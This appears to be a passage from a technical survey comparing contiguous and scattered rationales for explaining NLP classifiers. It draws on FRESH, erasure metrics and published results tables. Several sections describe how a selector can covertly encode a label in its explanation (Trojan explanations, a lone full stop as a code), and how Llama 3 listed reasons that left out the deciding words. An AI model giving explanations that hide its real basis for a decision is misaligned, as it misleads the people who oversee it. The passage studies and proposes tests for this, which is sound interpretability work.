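Guerreiro and Martins cut the rationales from three versions of Lei and colleagues' model both to a contiguous span and to the top k tokens. The models predicted better from the top k tokens in all 15 comparisons (three versions on five datasets). The largest difference was on long film reviews, where one version had an F1 of 0.84 with the top k tokens and 0.65 with spans.

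This result is less decisive than it looks because the models were trained on their own sampled masks, and the cut came only at test time. A forced span may simply have been less like the text the predictor was trained on. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma, too, needed its own selection rule at test time to perform well. This may partly explain why Jain and colleagues, who cut HardKuma's rationales to a fixed length and did not tune the model, got an F1 of only about 0.60 on SST with either type.

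Spans scored higher than top-k tokens on plausibility for beer reviews. Their agreement with human highlights was 0.35 to 0.42, against 0.17 to 0.27 for top-k tokens. The gap was partly due to the annotators having marked whole sentences. For hotel reviews there was almost no difference.

### FRESH

A fair test of the two types needs a predictor that has trained on the type it will receive. Jain and colleagues' own method does this. It is called FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding, and it trains the networks one after the other:

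1. Train a classifier on the full texts and their labels.
2. Use this classifier to score every token in every text.
3. Cut each text to the best span of k tokens or to the k highest-scored tokens.
4. Train a new classifier on the cut texts and the original labels.
5. For each new text, repeat the scoring and the cut, then give the result to the new classifier. The cut text is the rationale for its prediction.

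FRESH needs no sampling or penalty weights. For contiguous rationales, step 3 enforces contiguity as a fixed rule, so each one is a single span. The scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because FRESH uses that classifier only to help select the text to keep.

An optional network can learn to reproduce the masks from step 3. This did not improve predictions by itself, but it made it possible to add human rationales to the training data. Those rationales helped slightly on clinical trial abstracts and made no difference on reading-comprehension questions.

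Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets with BERT and two of its variants. SST and Movies contain film reviews to be classified by sentiment, and AG News contains news items to be sorted into four topics. The task in Evidence Inference is to determine what a clinical trial found about a treatment, and the task in MultiRC is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. Token importance scores came from attention or gradients. The table gives the average F1 over five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

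| Dataset | Average tokens kept | Full text | Attention, span | Attention, top-k | Gradients, span | Gradients, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 of 17 | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.70 (0.69–0.72) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| AG News | 6 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.85 (0.84–0.85) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Evidence Inference | 35 of 349 | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.67 (0.62–0.68) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) |
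| Movies | 218 of 728 | 0.95 | 0.93 (0.90–0.94) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| MultiRC | 59 of 297 | 0.68 | 0.63 (0.60–0.62) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |

(The average of 0.63 for attention spans on MultiRC lies outside its own range, so at least one of those published figures must be wrong.)

The FRESH results don't support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that top-k seems to do a bit better than spans. With attention scores, top-k is ahead on two datasets, the span is ahead on one, and two are tied. With gradient scores, the span is ahead on four of the five. Over all ten comparisons, spans average 0.006 higher in F1, which is too small to matter. The conclusion better fits the results from their version of Lei and colleagues' model, where top-k was ahead on four datasets, but that model had the same mismatch between training and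 testing as the ones in the SPECTRA comparison.

The ranges are a further reason for caution, because they overlap or touch in nine of the ten comparisons, including the one with the largest difference in averages (gradients on Evidence Inference). Overlapping ranges from five runs do not prove that the types are equally good, but they leave little reason to prefer either.

The exception is AG News with attention scores, where the worst top-k run (0.90) beat the best span run (0.89), possibly because the names and terms that identify a news topic are often spread over the whole item and a six-token span can cover only a few of them. The choice between spans and top-k tokens mattered very little on Movies, where a 218-token span is usually long enough to include plenty of opinion.

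### More scoring methods

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran FRESH with five scoring methods on six sets of reviews to test how well such models handle unfamiliar data. They also reported results for both contiguous and scattered rationales. Their scoring methods included scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLift, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a blank input.

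The next table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over five runs, for models tested on the same kind of review they were trained on. Each cell lists the top-k result first and the span result second.

| Dataset (share of text kept) | Scaled attention | Attention | DeepLift | Gradients × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 87.7 → 87.1 | 81.1 → 80.7 | 84.4 → 79.7 | 76.3 → 77.8 |
| IMDB film reviews (2%) | 87.9 → 83.2 | 80.4 → 75.6 | 87.2 → 82.5 | 59.8 → 62.7 |
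| Yelp (10%) | 94.0 → 91.8 | 90.4 → 81.7 | 93.6 → 89.0 | 70.5 → 81.8 |
| Amazon, digital music (20%) | 66.1 → 65.8 | 63.4 → 60.1 | 65.8 → 59.5 | 51.9 → 55.9 |
| Amazon, pantry (20%) | 67.3 → 63.5 | 62.6 → 62.0 | 67.2 → 58.0 | 48.6 → 50.0 |
| Amazon, instruments (20%) | 69.8 → 66.3 | 62.1 → 52.2 | 69.7 → 60.9 | 45.6 → 53.4 |

Spans have a lower F1 than top-k in all 18 comparisons with scaled attention, attention and DeepLift, and a higher F1 in all six with gradients multiplied by the input. A few of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The results for attention on SST closely match those of Jain and colleagues, who found an F1 of 0.81 for both spans and top-k at the same length.

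Most of the pattern holds when models are tested on unfamiliar data, such as when a model trained on Yelp is tested on IMDB. Spans improved the results for gradients multiplied by the input in 11 of 12 such tests, but lowered F1 for the other three methods in 27 of 36.

The table leaves out the fifth method, integrated gradients, because its published results for spans are unreliable. All 18 are identical to another method's result on the same test, almost certainly because of a copying error. On IMDB, for example, its F1 with spans is 82.5, the same as DeepLift's, and the standard deviations also match. Chrysostomou and Aletras present the difference between this score and the 59.7 with top-k as a sharp contrast between the types, but the true effect of spans on integrated gradients is unknown.

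Even without that figure, the choice of scoring method matters more than the choice of rationale type. On IMDB, changing the type moved F1 by less than 5 points for each of the four methods, while the best and worst methods were 28 points apart with top-k. Spans narrowed this gap on every dataset, including from about 24 points to 10 on Yelp.

### Why the better type depends on the scores

A span must replace some high-scored tokens with their neighbours. If the scores are good, this usually loses evidence, as when "ending" replaces "superb" in the film review. If the scores are poor, the neighbours may be more useful than the tokens they replace.

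Suppose a poor method gives 0.30 to "its", 0.25 to "ending", 0.20 to the first "a", 0.05 each to "truly" and "wonderful", and almost nothing to the other words. The top three tokens, "a", "its" and "ending", don't indicate whether the film is good. The best window is "its truly wonderful", which is enough to predict a positive label.

This explanation assumes that the method gives high scores to words near the evidence. Tests by Kamp and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption for gradients multiplied by the input, which agreed with other methods on phrases hardly more than expected by chance. But those tests used a different task and model, so the assumption could still hold for reviews.

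Another possibility is that spans are easier to use however they are chosen, because BERT learned from running text and a span keeps a negation next to the word it negates. If so, a span would help a poor scoring method even if its position were almost random. People in Jain and colleagues' user study also classified texts more accurately from random spans than from random scattered words. Training FRESH on random spans and random token sets would help to separate the two explanations, but neither study reports doing this.

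Rationale length probably matters too. On IMDB, 2% of a review is about five tokens, and a span that short can rarely include opinions from two different parts of a long review. Using spans instead of scattered tokens lowered the scores of the three better methods by almost 5 points each. In an SST sentence, where words are never far apart, spans lowered the scores of both attention methods by less than one point, although DeepLift's still fell by almost 5.

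### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as faithful by construction. The predictor receives only the rationale, so it cannot use any other part of the text. This is true however complex the predictor is, and for both spans and token sets.

The guarantee covers only the text FRESH selects from. On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the predictor also receives the full question, so its answer may depend partly on the question's wording.

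It also applies only to the new classifier. A hospital couldn't use FRESH to find out why its existing model flagged a patient's notes. The hospital would have to replace that model with one that reads only rationales, and the replacement may be less accurate. On SST, the best FRESH model in Jain and colleagues' tests had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that read the whole sentence.

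A high F1 for the new classifier also does not show that the scores were faithful to the original one. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected scoring methods with better sufficiency and comprehensiveness to produce better FRESH models, but they found no clear relationship. On IMDB, for example, DeepLift's top-scored tokens, at 2% of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.06, barely above the 0.05 for random tokens, yet a new classifier trained on DeepLift's selections reached an F1 of 87.2. The selected words were evidently useful for the task, even though removing them had little effect on the original model.

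The guarantee that a prediction comes from the rationale alone doesn't identify which words in the rationale mattered. This is a serious problem when the rationale is a 218-token span from a film review, though a minor one when it is three words long. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't narrow down a rationale after selecting it, and that they don't know how the predictor uses the rationale.

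"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction", the paper that introduced FRESH, also acknowledges that the method can't explain why it selected one piece of text and not another. The selector reads the whole text, so words outside the rationale can influence the choice. In a film review, "superb" might lead it to select "truly wonderful ending" but not appear in the rationale itself. The choice of tokens can also reveal the label that the selector expects, in which case the predictor may be responding to the selection as well as to the words.

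## What each type can show and what it can hide

A rationale conveys information through its words and through the choice of those words. The rationale type limits both because it determines which tokens can be selected together. Requiring a contiguous span can exclude the real evidence, while allowing scattered tokens gives a selector more ways to signal the label through its choice of tokens.

### Counting the possible rationales

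For a text of n tokens and a rationale of k tokens, the counts are:

possible spans = n − k + 1

possible token sets = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)

For the 12-token film review, these formulas give 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 three-token spans and 1,320 / 6 = 220 three-token sets. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to pick three tokens one after another, and we divide by 6 because each set can be picked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

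For the Evidence Inference abstracts, where Jain and colleagues kept about 35 of 349 tokens, the counts are:

spans: 349 − 35 + 1 = 315

token sets: (349 × 348 × … × 315) ÷ (35 × 34 × … × 1) ≈ 1.7 × 10^48 ≈ 2^160

One bit of information distinguishes two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number. A span has about 315 possible positions, so its position can carry at most 8.3 bits (2^8.3 ≈ 315), while the choice of a token set can carry about 160 bits.

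The type of explanation also determines which words can appear together. A token set can include any pair of tokens, but a 35-token span can include two tokens only if they are at most 34 places apart, which is true of 19% of the token pairs in such an abstract.

### What each type reveals

Some labels depend on words that are far apart. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, built film reviews from a template whose last sentence can change the meaning of the first. One begins "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and ends "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", so the film was resplendent. For a reader who knows the template, the token set {resplendent, reverse} is enough to explain a positive label. The shortest span with both words has nine tokens, including "hollow", which suggests the opposite. Any shorter span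 omits at least one of the two words and so hides that the label depends on both.

Token sets also do better when a text repeats its evidence in different words. If "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive label, the set {superb, truly, wonderful} includes both. The span "truly wonderful ending" wrongly suggests that the label would change without "wonderful". But when the text repeats a single word, most of a token set can be copies of that word. In a long review that uses "boring" eight times, the top eight tokens may all be "boring", while an eight-token span around one of them would also show what was boring.

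Negation is easier for a reader to understand in a span than in a scattered token set. For the positive review "not a dull scene and the songs are good", a two-word token set could be {not, good}, which reads as the opposite of the review because it leaves out "dull", the word that "not" applies to. The four-word span "not a dull scene" keeps "not" and "dull" together. But the span has to start in the right place, since "a dull scene and" is just as misleading as {not, good}.

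An explanation of a comparison often has to include even more of the phrase. The seven-word span "ibuprofen reduced pain no more than placebo" contains the whole finding, while the token set {ibuprofen, reduced, pain, placebo} suggests that the drug worked. The set {reduced, no, more, placebo} is closer to the finding, but the reader has to guess the missing words.

However, a span that makes sense to a reader can misrepresent the model. Suppose a classifier ignores the word "no" and wrongly predicts that the drug worked better than placebo. A reader shown the seven-word span as the rationale would assume that the classifier had used the whole comparison. The token set without "no" would be more accurate and would point to the fault. A span includes every word between its ends, so the presence of "no" is not evidence that the model used it. In a top-k set, it is at least weak evidence, because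 each token is selected by its own score. A more direct check is to replace "no more than" with "more than" and see whether the label changes.

A model can also rely on a single odd word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invented this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." They imagine a model that labels it negative because of "Iran" and would label it positive if the film were about Hawaii. A one-word rationale, which is both a span and a token set, would expose this. The three-word span "Iran, only disappointed" would obscure it, because "disappointed" looks like a good reason for a negative label. A three-word token set might include "disappointed" too, but only if that word had a high score of its own.

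### Minimal sufficient token sets

Neither type shows how the selected tokens work together. The mask for {superb, wonderful} is the same whether a classifier needs both words or either one would be enough.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a kind of token set that can show the difference. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features (tokens, for a text) that is enough for the model to reach the same decision when everything else is hidden. Carter and colleagues find these subsets by backward selection, which starts from the whole input and hides features step by step. One text can have several subsets that don't overlap. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) gives the conditions for a full collection:

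- Each subset alone keeps the probability of the label at or above a chosen threshold.
- No smaller part of a subset does so.
- The text that remains after hiding all the subsets does not reach the threshold.

If "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for the classifier, the collection contains two subsets, {superb} and {wonderful}. If the classifier needs both words, the collection contains only {superb, wonderful}.

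*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) used a similar procedure, called input reduction, and found a more troubling result. Input reduction repeatedly removes the least important words, as estimated from gradients, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People were less accurate on the shortened texts than on the full ones. The results were similar for several tasks, including sentiment analysis and the trivia game Quizbowl.

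Carter and colleagues present such fragments as concise rationales for the model's decision. On this view, a fragment that means nothing to people may reveal that the model relies on something people would not. *Pathologies of Neural Models* instead attributes the results to known defects of neural networks, which are overconfident and too sensitive to small changes in the input. As a partial remedy, it describes training the model further to be as uncertain as possible about the reduced texts. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, object that an input with hidden features is unlike the model's training data. This objection also applies to erasure tests.

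The objection is strong, but the fragments still have some value. A sufficient subset proves that the model gives a certain label to a certain fragment, though not that the same words produced the label when the model processed the full text. Changing a word within the full text, as in the example of Iran and Hawaii, gives better evidence because the input remains an ordinary sentence.

Every span is also a token set, so the smallest sufficient span is never shorter than the smallest sufficient set. If a classifier needs both "superb" and "wonderful", and eight words separate them, the smallest set has two tokens and the smallest span has ten. The eight words between them add nothing to the prediction, but they make the rationale read like normal text. A span can therefore look more meaningful than a token set even when the model behaves the same way, so requiring the fragment to be contiguous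 would not settle the dispute.

### How a selector can signal the label

The selector in a select-then-predict model reads the whole text, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe how this can make a rationale useless:

1. The selector works out the label from the full text.
2. It selects words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other.
3. The predictor recovers the label from the position of the words and ignores what they mean.

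They call this a Trojan explanation. The selected tokens themselves could also be the signal, for example commas for one label and full stops for the other. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives almost the same example, in which the entire rationale is a single punctuation mark. A selector can also signal a label by leaving out the evidence for every other label.

Jethani and colleagues proved that training can favour such codes in systems that train the selector and predictor together and penalise each selected feature. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under the training objective selects at most one feature per input. In their example with handwritten digits, a system called L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit from that selection with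 96% accuracy. The pixel's location can indicate which digit the selector has recognised, even though one pixel can't show what a digit looks like.

#### A definition of encoding

A code doesn't have to be this blatant. Puli and colleagues say that a rationale encodes the label when

P(label | selected words) ≠ P(label | selected words, and the selector chose them)

Suppose half of their template reviews reverse the adjectives, and each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative. "Resplendent" describes the day. In the half with a reversal, it applies to the film, so the label is positive. In the other half, the film has its own adjective, which is positive half the time. Given only the presence of "resplendent", the probability of a positive label is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the selector always returns the adjective that applies to the film, its choice of "resplendent"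 raises the probability to 1. The additional 0.25 comes from "reverse", a word outside the rationale.

Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to label such reviews and to list all the words behind its choice. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

The same problem could arise with patient records, as in Jethani and colleagues' example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. Images of the heart are informative if a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the test is normal. A rationale that contains only the relevant scan hides the role of the blood test. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours leaving out features that, like the blood test, only determine where the evidence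 lies. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to features that matter only through their sign, and finds that L2X and a similar system, INVASE, can still leak information.

#### Evidence from text models

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether masks from text models contain a signal. They trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives its accuracy in percent. A dash means they could not get training to converge.

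| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

Accuracy is above chance in every case, though sometimes only slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove that the predictors use the signal. A mask is as long as its text, so it may predict the label only because text length correlates with it. Selecting words for their meaning could also produce a pattern, for example if favourable reviews tend to begin with praise. The chance baseline is also low, because it assumes that a model predicts all labels equally often. The results show that a signal is available, but not how much of the models' accuracy depends on it.

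Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how a code can develop by accident. Suppose every beer review contains full stops, so full stops carry no information about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to include one in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If the two labels are equally common, a rationale with a full stop has a 60% chance of coming from a positive review. The predictor learns this, and training then pushes the selector to widen the difference. In one example, which Liu and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, the selector returned only a full stop for a review of a beer's appearance, and the predictor gave the correct label.

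They also trained a predictor on random selections of 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same selections. The first predictor's accuracy was lower on new reviews. The random selector had no information about the labels, so the predictor had probably memorised accidental patterns in the training texts. The experiment shows how readily a predictor learns from meaningless text, which is the first step in Liu and colleagues' account, but it doesn't demonstrate a code.

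One remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which searches each text for selections that lead the predictor to a wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those selections as uninformative.

### Whether contiguity prevents leakage

Requiring contiguity shrinks the channel from about 160 bits to 8.3 in the abstracts, but a two-class label needs only one bit. A selector can convey the label by returning the first span for one class and the last span for the other. Only a rationale as long as the text would rule this out, because the text would then contain just one possible span. With 315 positions, a selector could even signal the predicted probability in steps of about a third of a percentage point. Jethani and colleagues' proof also holds unchanged for spans, since a single selected token is already contiguous.

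The soft penalty on switches is no better, and may even reward a code. In Lei and colleagues' model, a three-word phrase in the middle of a review incurs a penalty of 7λ₁. A selector could instead return nothing for one label, with no penalty, and the first word of the text for the other, with a penalty of 3λ₁. Both the length and contiguity penalties would be lower for this code than for a real phrase. Liu and colleagues' model also penalised switches, and it still produced the full stop.

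Hiding the positions helps somewhat. In FRESH, the predictor receives the selected words without the gaps around them, so it can't directly distinguish the first span from the last. The words may still reveal a span's position, because the last span of a review usually ends in a full stop and a span from the middle of a sentence contains none. FRESH also trains the two networks separately, which removes the incentive to develop a shared code.

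#### A test for leakage

According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024), a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. One case in which a change outside the rationale changes the selection is enough to prove that a selector leaks.

Both standard rules fail this test. In the film review, the best three-token window is "truly wonderful ending", with a total score of 0.59. If we replace "film" with "masterpiece", give the new word a score of 0.60 and keep the other scores the same, the best window becomes "masterpiece that earns", with a total of 0.69, although no word in the old window has changed. The top-k set also changes, from "superb", "truly" and "wonderful" to "superb", "masterpiece" and "wonderful". In both cases, the original rationale therefore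 carries the information that the text has no stronger word elsewhere.

This kind of leakage is usually much less serious than a deliberate code, and a span limits it because 8.3 bits of position can't convey much about the other 314 tokens of an abstract, whereas the choice of a token set can convey far more.

Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, avoids leakage by revealing features in stages. At each stage, the selector uses only the features it has already revealed, and it can't remove any of them. This works much better for token sets than for spans. A SUWR selector must choose its first token before any text is revealed and must keep that token in the rationale. If the rationale must be a 35-token span, every other token in it must be within 34 places of the first one chosen. A token-set selector can reveal a few words in one place and then choose others elsewhere in the text.

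Contiguity can even make leakage harder to avoid. In the template review with the reversed adjectives, a token set can include both "resplendent" and "reverse" with two tokens, but a span of fewer than nine tokens has to leave one out. If the selector used the missing word to choose the right adjective, the rationale depends on a word that the reader can't see.

#### Detecting a code

High accuracy from the rationale alone does not rule out the possibility that the rationale encodes the label. Some evaluations train a new predictor on the altered texts, but *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that this predictor can learn a code based on the locations of the removed features. Puli and colleagues prove that two such evaluations can give their best possible score to a rationale that encodes the label. One of these, which they call FRESH, makes predictions from the text left after the rationale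 is removed, whereas Jain and colleagues' FRESH trains on the rationale itself.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a better check, EVAL-X. They train an evaluator on texts with randomly hidden features, so the choice of what to hide can't contain information about the label. They then give it the rationales. If the original predictor was accurate and the evaluator is not, the selection probably encoded the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* uses a 10% drop as its criterion.

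EVAL-X needs some adjustment to compare spans with scattered token sets. During training it hides each feature, here a token, with a probability of one half, so the evaluator would typically see about 175 of an abstract's 349 tokens. A 35-token rationale of either type would be unfamiliar, and an unbroken span would be especially unusual. A poor score for a span might therefore reflect the evaluator's training rather than a code. It would be fairer to train one evaluator on random 35-token spans and another on random sets of 35 tokens.

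Puli and colleagues also show that, when rationales must be short, EVAL-X can rank one that encodes the label above one that does not. Their measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that comes from the selection itself. With a large enough penalty, it ranks every encoding rationale below every non-encoding one, although errors in the estimated probabilities can still distort the scores.

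Spans can also be checked more simply, by plotting their starting positions for each predicted label. A span of known length varies only in its starting position, so the plot would readily reveal a first-or-last code. A token set has no comparable summary, and finding a pattern in it may require a trained classifier like Jacovi and Goldberg's. Neither check would catch a code in the words themselves, such as one that uses the full stop.

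Jacovi and Goldberg solve this by reversing the order of the steps. A predictor first labels the full text. A selector then looks for a rationale, and the predictor checks that the rationale alone leads to the same label. The selector can't cause the decision, because the predictor has already made it. This works with both spans and token sets. The rationale is evidence that supports the label, but the method no longer guarantees that the predictor used only those words.

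## How the type changes sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Erasure tests run an existing classifier on altered text, and the rationale type affects how the text is altered. Removing a span leaves one gap, while removing a token set can leave as many gaps as there are tokens. When only the rationale is kept, the input is a phrase for a span and usually a list of words for a token set.

### Repeated evidence and complete phrases

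In the film review, the token set {superb, truly, wonderful} contains both strong cues, "superb" and "wonderful", while the span "truly wonderful ending" contains only the second. Suppose either cue is enough for a confident positive label. These are invented probabilities for such a classifier, which gives "positive" 0.95 on the full review:

| Rationale | Probability from rationale alone | Probability after removing it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
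|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token set | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Span | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The two rationales are equally sufficient because one cue is enough. Removing the span leaves "superb" in the text, so confidence barely falls, while removing the token set takes out both cues. The span's comprehensiveness is low because the rest of the text contains a substitute for "wonderful", not because the classifier ignored that word.

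If the classifier needed both cues, removing either one would destroy the prediction. The span would then be about as comprehensive as the token set, but it would no longer be sufficient.

Because a span can keep a whole comparison together, it is sometimes the more sufficient type. Chrysostomou and Aletras print part of a clinical-trial abstract that compares two bone grafts, an autograft (the patient's own bone) and a substitute called β-CPP. Patients had better Lenke scores, a rating of bone fusion, with the autograft at 3 and 6 months. At 12 months there was no difference. Suppose the question is about the scores at 3 months, and the rationale can have ten words:

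- span: "autograft showed significantly better Lenke scores than the study sides"
- token set: {control, autograft, significantly, better, Lenke, scores, β-CPP, no, difference, months}

The span gives the direction of the comparison. The token set mixes words from two opposite findings and doesn't show which finding belongs to which date. A classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the span and 0.50 on the token set. With these invented figures, sufficiency is 0.95 for the span and 0.60 for the token set.

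### Normalised scores

To keep empty rationales from scoring well, Carton and colleagues normalise both measures by the null difference, which is how much confidence the classifier gains from reading the text at all:

null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(blank input))

The null difference is equal to 1 minus the sufficiency of a blank input. The normalised measures are:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of a blank input) ÷ null difference

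normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

The first formula simplifies to 1 − (drop in confidence ÷ null difference), which counts any negative drop as zero. Carton and colleagues limit both results to the range from 0 to 1. A rationale scores 0 on normalised sufficiency if it is no better than a blank input, and 1 if it fully preserves the prediction.

If the film classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.45 on a blank input, the null difference is 0.50. Both rationales then have a normalised sufficiency of 0.90. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.80 for the token set and 0.08 for the span. When the null difference is zero, both normalised measures are undefined because their formulas divide by it.

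Normalisation doesn't make scores from different models interchangeable. Carton and colleagues found that both normalised measures could keep changing during training after accuracy had stabilised. A fair comparison of contiguous spans and scattered token sets must therefore use the same trained classifier.

### Results on four datasets

The most direct comparison is in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2022), where Chrysostomou and Aletras tested both types on four datasets. They used three classifiers from the BERT family, including RoBERTa and SciBERT, which is trained on scientific papers. They scored tokens with attention, scaled attention, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, DeepLift and LIME.

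The table shows normalised scores for the best fixed settings, which use one scoring method, one length and one type for the whole dataset. Higher is better on both measures.

| Dataset | Classifier | Share of text | Sufficiency, top-k | Sufficiency, span | Comprehensiveness, top-k | Comprehensiveness, span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | BERT | 20% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| MultiRC | RoBERTa | 20% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
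| AG News | BERT | 20% | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Evidence Inference | SciBERT | 10% | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On SST, AG News and Evidence Inference, spans are more sufficient and top-k tokens are more comprehensive, as in the invented examples. Explanations that pair a span in one text with a span in another show a similar pattern. On MultiRC, top-k tokens are more sufficient and spans are more comprehensive.

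The sufficiency advantage comes almost entirely from Evidence Inference. Without that dataset, average sufficiency is 0.39 for top-k and 0.40 for spans. The top-k advantage in comprehensiveness is spread more evenly across datasets, at 0.08 on SST, 0.11 on AG News and 0.25 on Evidence Inference.

The table compares the two types using the best scoring method for each, which may not be the same method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of type. Chrysostomou and Aletras also didn't test the differences between types for statistical significance, so a gap of 0.03 on SST is weak evidence of a difference.

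As a partial check, they repeated the measurements, choosing first the length separately for each text, then the scoring method, then both. Top-k remained more comprehensive on SST, AG News and Evidence Inference in every setting, and spans remained more comprehensive on MultiRC. The sufficiency result for AG News was less stable. When the scoring method varied by text at a fixed length, top-k led 0.44 to 0.42.

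#### Why MultiRC might be different

In MultiRC, the evidence for or against an answer usually comes from several sentences. Carton and colleagues studied this kind of dependence by removing random tokens from human rationales, a few at a time, and recording how both scores fell. They expected two patterns:

- If the rationale contains repeated evidence, sufficiency should fall slowly, because other tokens still support the label. Comprehensiveness should fall fast, because any token returned to the rest of the text can support the label there.
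- If the tokens depend on each other, sufficiency should fall fast, because the remaining tokens are incomplete. Comprehensiveness should fall slowly, because a token returned to the rest of the text is of little use without the others.

SST matched the first pattern. MultiRC mostly matched the second, although its comprehensiveness fell quickly at first.

Dependence between distant sentences could explain both reversals on MultiRC. A single span would rarely contain all the necessary sentences, so it would be insufficient. But removing even one necessary sentence could undermine the prediction, and removing a block of text does this more thoroughly than removing scattered words.

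MultiRC was the only dataset tested with RoBERTa, so the reversal could instead come from the classifier. The sufficiency scores on MultiRC, 0.12 and 0.07, are also so low that neither type preserves much of the prediction.

A third measurement casts doubt on the comprehensiveness reversal. Chrysostomou and Aletras masked each rationale and calculated F1, treating the classifier's labels for the full texts as correct. A lower F1 means that removing the rationale changed more labels. At the best fixed settings, top-k had the lower F1 on all four datasets:

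| Dataset | F1 after masking top-k | F1 after masking span |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| AG News | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 32.6 | 55.3 |

On MultiRC, removing a span reduced confidence more on average than removing scattered tokens, but changed slightly fewer labels. Both can happen because, with two classes, a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the predicted label unchanged, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it.

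### Choosing the type for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras also search for the best type and scoring method, as well as the best length. For each text, they form a rationale for every combination of scoring method, type and length up to a cap, mask each one in turn, and keep the one that changes the classifier's output most.

The average MultiRC text has 305 words, so capping explanations at 20% of the text leaves 61 possible lengths. Trying each length with twelve combinations of method and type would take 732 runs of the classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras instead increased the length in steps of 2% of the text, which reduces this to 120 runs.

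They measured the change in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the list of label probabilities for the full text, Q is the list after masking, and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ × Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q ÷ M)

The sums run over all labels, and the divergence is zero if masking changes nothing. For the film review, P is (0.95, 0.05), and Q is (0.55, 0.45) without the token set and (0.91, 0.09) without the span. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.119 for the token set and 0.003 for the span, so the procedure would choose the token set.

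The next table compares the results with the best fixed settings. The middle column gives the best score when the type is the same for every text and at least one of the other choices is made separately for each text.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, best fixed | Comprehensiveness, one type throughout | Comprehensiveness, all chosen per text | Sufficiency, best fixed | Sufficiency, all chosen per text |
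|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

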